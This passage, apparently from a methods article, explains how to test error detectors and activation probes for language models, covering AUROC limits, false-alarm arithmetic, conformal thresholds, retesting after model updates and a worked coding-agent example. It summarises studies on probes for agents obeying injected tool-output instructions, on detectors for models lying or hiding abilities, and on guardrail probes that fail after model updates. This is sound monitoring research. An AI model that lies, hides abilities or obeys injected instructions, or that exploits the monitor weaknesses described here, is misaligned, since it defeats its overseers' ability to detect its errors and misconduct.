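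The 8B correctness probe also missed many errors that the model could no longer recover from. It gave 81% of the solutions lost partway at least a 0.5 probability of being correct, compared with 47% of near misses. This resembles the result for associated factual errors, since in both cases the model is committed to a wrong answer. But a second probe on the same activations, trained on success rates after restarting, tended to score the lost solutions lower than the near misses. The two probes differed in several other ways, so their training labels may not be the only reason for the different ordering. Still, the result shows that a correctness probe can leave useful information in the activations unused.

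### Which signals should carry over

Uncertainty scores avoid some of the shortcuts that a trained probe can learn, but they miss errors that a model makes confidently. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* proposes a way to make these scores more general. The method simulates a conversation after the model's first answer and measures sudden changes in uncertainty. Across several domains, these changes were larger when the first answer was a hallucination.

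The last column of the table gives predictions based on the controls, and researchers have tested only some of them.

| Signal | What the controls show | Where it should carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | A model's own activations add a little on factual questions that divide models, and nothing on mathematics. False associations can look like knowledge. | Other factual questions, especially about obscure subjects, and decisions about when to search. It should help little with calculations or with tool arguments taken from a conversation. |
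| Difficulty | Another model's activations predict success about as well on full test sets. Within-problem AUROC removes this signal. | Choosing which problems to check or attempt, if the new problems are hard for similar reasons. It can't help choose between attempts at one problem. |
| Token uncertainty | It held up when ParaRel's topics changed, but was at chance on associated errors. | Tasks with answers of similar length and form, where the model is unsure when it is wrong. Thresholds will often need resetting. |
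| Agreement between samples | It scored 0.84 on unassociated errors and 0.62 on associated ones. | Tasks where mistakes vary between attempts and final answers are easy to compare. It should miss repeated errors in facts, code or tool calls. |
| Surface cues | A small text encoder scored up to 0.83 on factual questions, and one rule about task type scored 0.71 on RAGTruth. | Only tasks where the same topic, format or length accompanies errors in the same way. |

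## Testing a detector before it is relied on

Predictions about which signals carry over can help someone choose a detector, but only a test on the intended work can show how well it performs there. The evidence supports this procedure:

1. Name the errors that matter, decide what happens after an alarm, and check the labels.
2. Hold out whole domains for testing, and keep all attempts at one problem in the same split.
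3. Choose the layer and threshold without data from the new task, then test the detector as it stands.
4. Compare it with token probability, a text-only classifier and a prompted model.
5. Refit it on a small labelled sample from the new task and measure the gain.
6. Report results for each domain, with confidence intervals, at the threshold that users will apply.
7. Test again after any change of model, prompt or tools.

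### Why AUROC is not enough

An alarm is useful only if enough alarms are correct, and that depends on how common errors are. If a detector flags a share r of wrong outputs (its recall) and a share f of right ones (its false-alarm rate), and a share p of all outputs are wrong, then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose a detector catches 70% of wrong outputs and flags 10% of right ones. For 1,000 outputs:

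| Share of outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 210 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 75% |
| 2% | 14 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 12.5% |

The detector ranks outputs equally well in both rows, so its AUROC is the same. In the second row, a person who reads every flagged output sees seven false alarms for each real error. That may still be acceptable if the follow-up check is automatic, because running tests on the 112 flagged programs finds 70% of the broken ones with 11% of the work of testing every program.

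A recall of 70% with 10% false alarms is also harder to reach than it may seem. If the scores of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width,

recall = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) + Φ⁻¹(f))

| AUROC | Recall at 10% false alarms | Recall at 5% | Recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 29% | 18% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 46% | 32% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 57% | 30% |

Detectors moved to mathematics, code or tool calls have mostly scored below 0.90. Real scores can also be worse than these curves imply. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that predict whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts. Gao then grouped the attempts into cases of ten and set a threshold in advance to limit false alarms to at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe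 attempt.

Comparing detectors by AUROC can therefore lead to choosing the wrong one. In another of Gao's experiments, on predicting refusals, a probe trained specifically to do well at low false-alarm rates had a lower AUROC than the ordinary probe (0.918 against 0.934). But at the threshold meant to give 10% false alarms, it had higher recall (81% against 78%) and a lower false-alarm rate (6.7% against 8.7%). The result was exploratory, and a similar attempt with a 5% false-alarm target cut recall from 72% to 57%.

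### False alarms add up over a trajectory

A detector that scores every step of an agent's work has many chances to raise a false alarm. If steps are independent and each correct step has a false-alarm rate of f, the share of faultless n-step trajectories with at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A detector with a 10% false-alarm rate per step would flag about 88% of faultless 20-step trajectories (1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88). Keeping that share to 10% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per step.

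Steps in a real trajectory are rarely independent. Gao points out that without independence, a per-step false-alarm rate of f over n steps could produce a rate for the whole trajectory anywhere between f and n·f, up to a maximum of 100%. For 20 steps at 10% each, the range is 10% to 100%, so the per-step rate is a poor guide. It is better to set the threshold using the highest score from each faultless trajectory, because this counts false alarms per trajectory, as users will experience them.

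### How many correct outputs the test needs

Showing that a detector has a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of no alarms on n independent correct outputs would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. Supporting a rate below 1% with 95% confidence therefore takes 299 correct outputs with no alarms. If there is one alarm, 473 correct outputs are needed.

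For a maximum rate α and a permitted chance δ of being wrong, the general rule for a test with no alarms is

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ = 0.05, this gives 59 correct outputs for a 5% rate and 29 for a 10% rate. In one of Gao's tests, on tasks in a web application, a probe for predicting task failure had an AUROC of 0.87. But Gao had only 23 independent groups of tasks for setting the threshold, too few even for a 10% rate, so the procedure set no threshold.

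The outputs used to test a detector have to be independent. Ten correct attempts at each of 30 problems make 300 outputs, but a detector that responds to the problem rather than the attempt will treat all ten attempts alike, so the sample contains far fewer than 300 independent outputs.

Measuring recall requires a separate sample of wrong outputs. If a detector catches 35 of 50 errors, its estimated recall is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%.

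### Choosing the target and checking the labels

Which errors to label depends on what will be done when the detector raises an alarm. For code, labeling whether a program is correct or whether a verdict is correct also affects which baseline is hard to beat. Campos and colleagues found that output confidence was a strong baseline for choosing which programs to test in a new programming language, but a weak one for deciding which verdicts to trust. For an agent, the target should exclude errors that an ordinary program can catch, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, because including them can raise the score without making the detector more useful.

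Labels from any source also need checking, because tests can miss faults in code and language-model judges make mistakes. Checking a few hundred labels would be safer than checking a small sample, which gives only a rough estimate. For example, the 84% agreement that Obeso and colleagues found on 50 entities has a 95% interval of about 71% to 92%. Planting known errors can show how many the labeller misses, but the detector's own test should use mistakes the model really made, since detectors can do well on planted bugs and badly on natural ones.

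### Splitting the data and choosing settings

A random split puts similar examples in both training and testing, so the test should hold out whole domains, such as all the tasks from certain code repositories. All attempts at one problem should also go in the same split. Otherwise, if the model failed a problem in the training data, the detector can recognise that problem in the test and predict failure without detecting any mistake. Campos and colleagues assigned 60% of the problems in each benchmark to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing, and kept all attempts at each problem in the same set.

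The first test should use a layer and threshold chosen only with labels from the original task, which for a trivia probe means trivia labels. Choosing a layer with labels from the new task can make the probe look better than it would be in use. Campos and colleagues chose a layer using four fifths of the original task's problems, measured the result on the remaining fifth, and repeated this over 20 random splits. They then applied the chosen layer to the new task.

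*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The harmless requests in the validation data had nothing to do with coding, while those in the test data were all about coding. A threshold that worked only on the validation data would therefore do badly in the test.

### Three baselines

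Comparing a trained detector with token probability shows whether the detector adds anything to a signal that needs no labels. Token probability was hard to beat when Campos and colleagues tested detectors of program correctness on a new benchmark. Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier shows how much of the probe's score could come from shortcuts in the wording.

The third baseline is a language model asked directly whether the output is wrong. Research on lie detection supports including it. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a report on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies from open models in 12 settings, including pressure to misstate facts and incentives to hide an ability. They trained Gemma-3 models to detect half of the lie types and tested them on the other half.

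Training raised the detector's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie it was trained on. On held-out types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the same model without training. Training on more types of lie did not improve transfer. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no training. A test on only the trained types would have made the detector look excellent. Its 0.70 to 0.75 on the held-out types might still have looked like a useful gain without the prompted baseline for comparison.

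However, this study covers lies, and its labelling rules explicitly exclude honest mistakes. A model that lies has usually given a different answer when asked neutrally, so it may be able to recognise the lie later, whereas a model that holds a false belief may repeat it when asked to check its work. A prompted model may therefore be a weaker baseline for errors than for lies. For instance, prompting did poorly when Obeso and colleagues used it to check models' long answers.

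The wording of the question also matters. Hopkins and colleagues got better results by asking whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than by asking the model whether it had lied. Both forms are worth trying, as is using a second model as the judge, before concluding that a probe beats prompting. Their labels were also uncertain, since about 25% changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with fuller information.

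### Refitting on a small sample

If the original detector does badly, the next step is to train new ones on labelled outputs from the new task and compare them. The comparison should include a probe trained only on the new sample and one trained on trivia plus the new sample. If the two score the same, the trivia data didn't help. Repeating the comparison with 50, 100, 200 and 400 labelled outputs shows how much each increase in labels improves the scores.

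Difference-of-means probes on trivia needed only 160 labelled questions. But Campos and colleagues leave to future work whether a few labels are enough to adapt code detectors, so any gain from a few labels has to be measured case by case.

The sample should cover the range of work the detector will see. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports the finding in its title for probes that detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and failures to follow instructions, using 14 test sets. The result only indirectly supports choosing a varied sample over one made up of the hardest cases, because the training data was synthetic and only detecting failures to follow instructions resembles error detection.

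### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps a chosen error rate below a limit. Azizian and colleagues used it to decide which answers to accept as right. In their results, a false positive is a wrong answer that the detector accepts, whereas in the rest of this section a false alarm is a right answer that the detector flags. Their recall is the share of right answers that the detector accepts.

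The method uses n wrong answers with known confidence scores. To accept at most a share α of future wrong answers, it sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of those scores, where

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

Suppose α = 0.3 and nine wrong answers have confidence scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.38, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.78. Then k = 7, so the threshold is the seventh-lowest score, 0.55. The score of a new wrong answer is equally likely to fall in any of ten places: below all nine scores, in one of the eight gaps between them, or above them all. Three of these places are above 0.55, so the chance of accepting the answer is 30%.

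This works only if the new wrong answer comes from the same kind of data as the nine. If every wrong answer on a new task scored 0.2 higher, five of the nine would exceed 0.55, and the detector would accept more than half of the wrong answers.

Azizian and colleagues tested this on unseen tasks, again leaving one dataset out of training at a time. They aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers, and compared a plain probe threshold, the standard conformal method, and a multi-task version that allows for variation between tasks.

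| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Standard conformal | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Multi-task conformal | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The standard method met the target on average, but in about a fifth of the tests it accepted 47% or more of the wrong answers. An average over several tasks gives little assurance to someone who uses the detector on only one task.

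The multi-task version accepted far fewer wrong answers, but it also rejected three quarters of the right ones. The answers it did accept were only slightly more reliable. If half of all answers were wrong, then based on the average rates, roughly 31% of the answers accepted by the standard method would be wrong, compared with 27% for the multi-task version, though the rates vary between tasks. If a score ranks a new task's answers poorly, a stricter threshold won't fix the ranking.

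The same assumption failed in Gao's agent tests. The method gave 95% confidence that false alarms would occur on at most 10% of safe cases, provided that new cases resembled the old ones. On the test set, the rates were 18.7% to 20.0%. If both sets had come from the same population, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been only about 0.2%.

### Reporting results by domain

A result pooled across domains can hide large differences between them. In Gao's agent test, all the correct alarms at the 5% setting came from tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging app. A detector that used only the visible history raised false alarms on 14% of the safe Slack cases, compared with 2.7% of safe cases overall. Separate results for each domain would show users where the detector is useful and where it creates extra work.

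For each domain, a report should give recall, the false-alarm rate and precision at the chosen threshold, as well as the pooled and within-problem AUROC. Confidence intervals should treat problems as the unit, since attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Campos and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples of whole problems and calculated the difference between two detectors on each sample. They also found that repeating a run on another machine could change an AUROC by up to 0.02, so smaller gaps between individual results mean little.

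Generalised linear mixed models, a type of statistical model, are another way to estimate uncertainty. NIST, the US standards institute, demonstrated them on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases, the mixed models measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, does not cover agent evaluations. Many of its practices apply to agents, but agents also raise questions about reliability, the software around the model, and the design of the test environment.

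### Lessons from production

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the use of probes in public versions of Gemini. These probes are meant to detect misuse in a user's request, not errors in an answer, but two of the problems the researchers encountered also matter for error detection.

A probe's accuracy can change with the length of the text. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in very long ones, because the harmless text diluted the signal. Using the highest token score instead solved that problem, but one such probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers selected a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. A trivia probe moved to agent transcripts faces a similar change in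 length, so its test should include transcripts as long as those it will be used on.

Because attacks are rare, the researchers gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks when they chose a threshold. The selected probe had a weighted test error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error than either alone, although the error bars were wide. The probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to Gemini. An error detector could likewise send only uncertain outputs to a more expensive judge or a test suite.

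### When to test again

Updating a model can ruin a detector's threshold without much effect on AUROC. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes for harmful prompts fixed while replacing the underlying model with a newer public version. The thresholds were set for a 1% false-alarm rate.

In the worst case, switching from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version raised the false alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Switching from version 0.1 of the chat model to version 0.2 cut false alarms to about a twentieth of their earlier rate, but recall fell from 74% to 37%. AUROC again changed little, from 0.978 to 0.973, so checking AUROC alone would have missed both failures.

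Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine tests in the first part of the study. Error detectors are harder to repair this way because an updated model writes new answers, which someone has to check for errors, whereas a harmless prompt stays harmless. Checking code may only require rerunning the tests, but checking long factual answers can require another round of searches.

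A detector also needs a new test when the prompt or tools change, because the model then processes different text before the probe reads its activations. Even small talk after a statement disrupted some truth probes. There is no agreed schedule for retesting when nothing obvious has changed. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on workshops and a literature review, list how often to monitor as an open question. They also warn that controlled tests before release can't cover everything that happens in real use, so a sample of outputs from daily work should go through the same checks.

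### A trivia probe for a coding agent

Suppose a company's coding agent runs on a model with public weights. An engineer has a linear probe that scores 0.85 on the model's TriviaQA answers and wants to use it to choose which patches (sets of code changes) need a slow review. The figures in this example are invented.

The engineer defines an error as a finished patch that passes the existing tests but fails a hidden set, as about 30% of patches do. Ordinary software already catches syntax errors, and comparing the agent's final report with the test log catches false reports of success. The probe scores each finished patch once, so false alarms don't add up over the agent's steps. A reviewer reads 200 patches that passed the hidden tests to estimate how many faults those tests miss.

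The engineer collects 900 tasks from 90 repositories and has the agent attempt each task four times. She assigns each repository to a single group, with 200 tasks for refitting, 100 for setting new thresholds and 600 for the final test. All four attempts count towards within-task AUROC, but only the first counts towards recall and false alarms. The 100 threshold tasks should provide about 70 correct first attempts, which is too few to support a claim of less than 1% false alarms.

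The engineer first tests the detector with the layer and threshold chosen on trivia, then resets the threshold, runs the three baselines and fits a new probe. For simplicity, we assume that every new threshold gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 10% in the test, and we calculate recall from AUROC with the bell-curve formula.

| Detector | AUROC | Within-task AUROC | Correct patches flagged | Wrong patches caught |
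|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia probe, trivia threshold | 0.60 | 0.51 | 45% | 59% |
| Trivia probe, new threshold | 0.60 | 0.51 | 10% | 18% |
| Token probability | 0.68 | 0.55 | 10% | 27% |
| Text-only classifier | 0.70 | 0.53 | 10% | 29% |
| Prompted model | 0.75 | 0.60 | 10% | 37% |
| Probe refitted on 200 tasks | 0.79 | 0.61 | 10% | 44% |

With its old threshold, the trivia probe flags 59% of the wrong patches, but only 36% of the patches it flags are wrong. A reviewer who picked patches at random would find errors in 30%. With a new threshold, the probe catches fewer errors than token probability, which needs no training. The engineer should therefore reject the trivia probe.

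The refitted probe is more promising, since about 65% of its alarms are correct. But the final test contains only about 180 wrong patches, so the probe's recall of 44% has a 95% interval of roughly 37% to 51%, and the interval would probably be wider if it accounted for similarities between patches from the same repository. The probe's lead over the prompted model could be due to chance. The engineer can check this by resampling whole repositories, and can look at the results for each type of repository in case the gain comes from only a few. If the lead is not clear, the engineer can choose whichever detector costs less, or send the probe's uncertain cases to the prompted model.

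Both have within-task AUROCs of about 0.6, so neither is much good at choosing the best of four attempts. The company should therefore use the detector only to decide which patches to review.

Later, the company switches to a stronger model that gets only 5% of patches wrong. Even if the refitted probe kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct would fall from 65% to 19%. Both rates may also have changed, because the probe now reads a different model's activations. Before using it again, the engineer has to run the new agent on the tasks, mark its patches with the hidden tests, refit the probe and set a new threshold.
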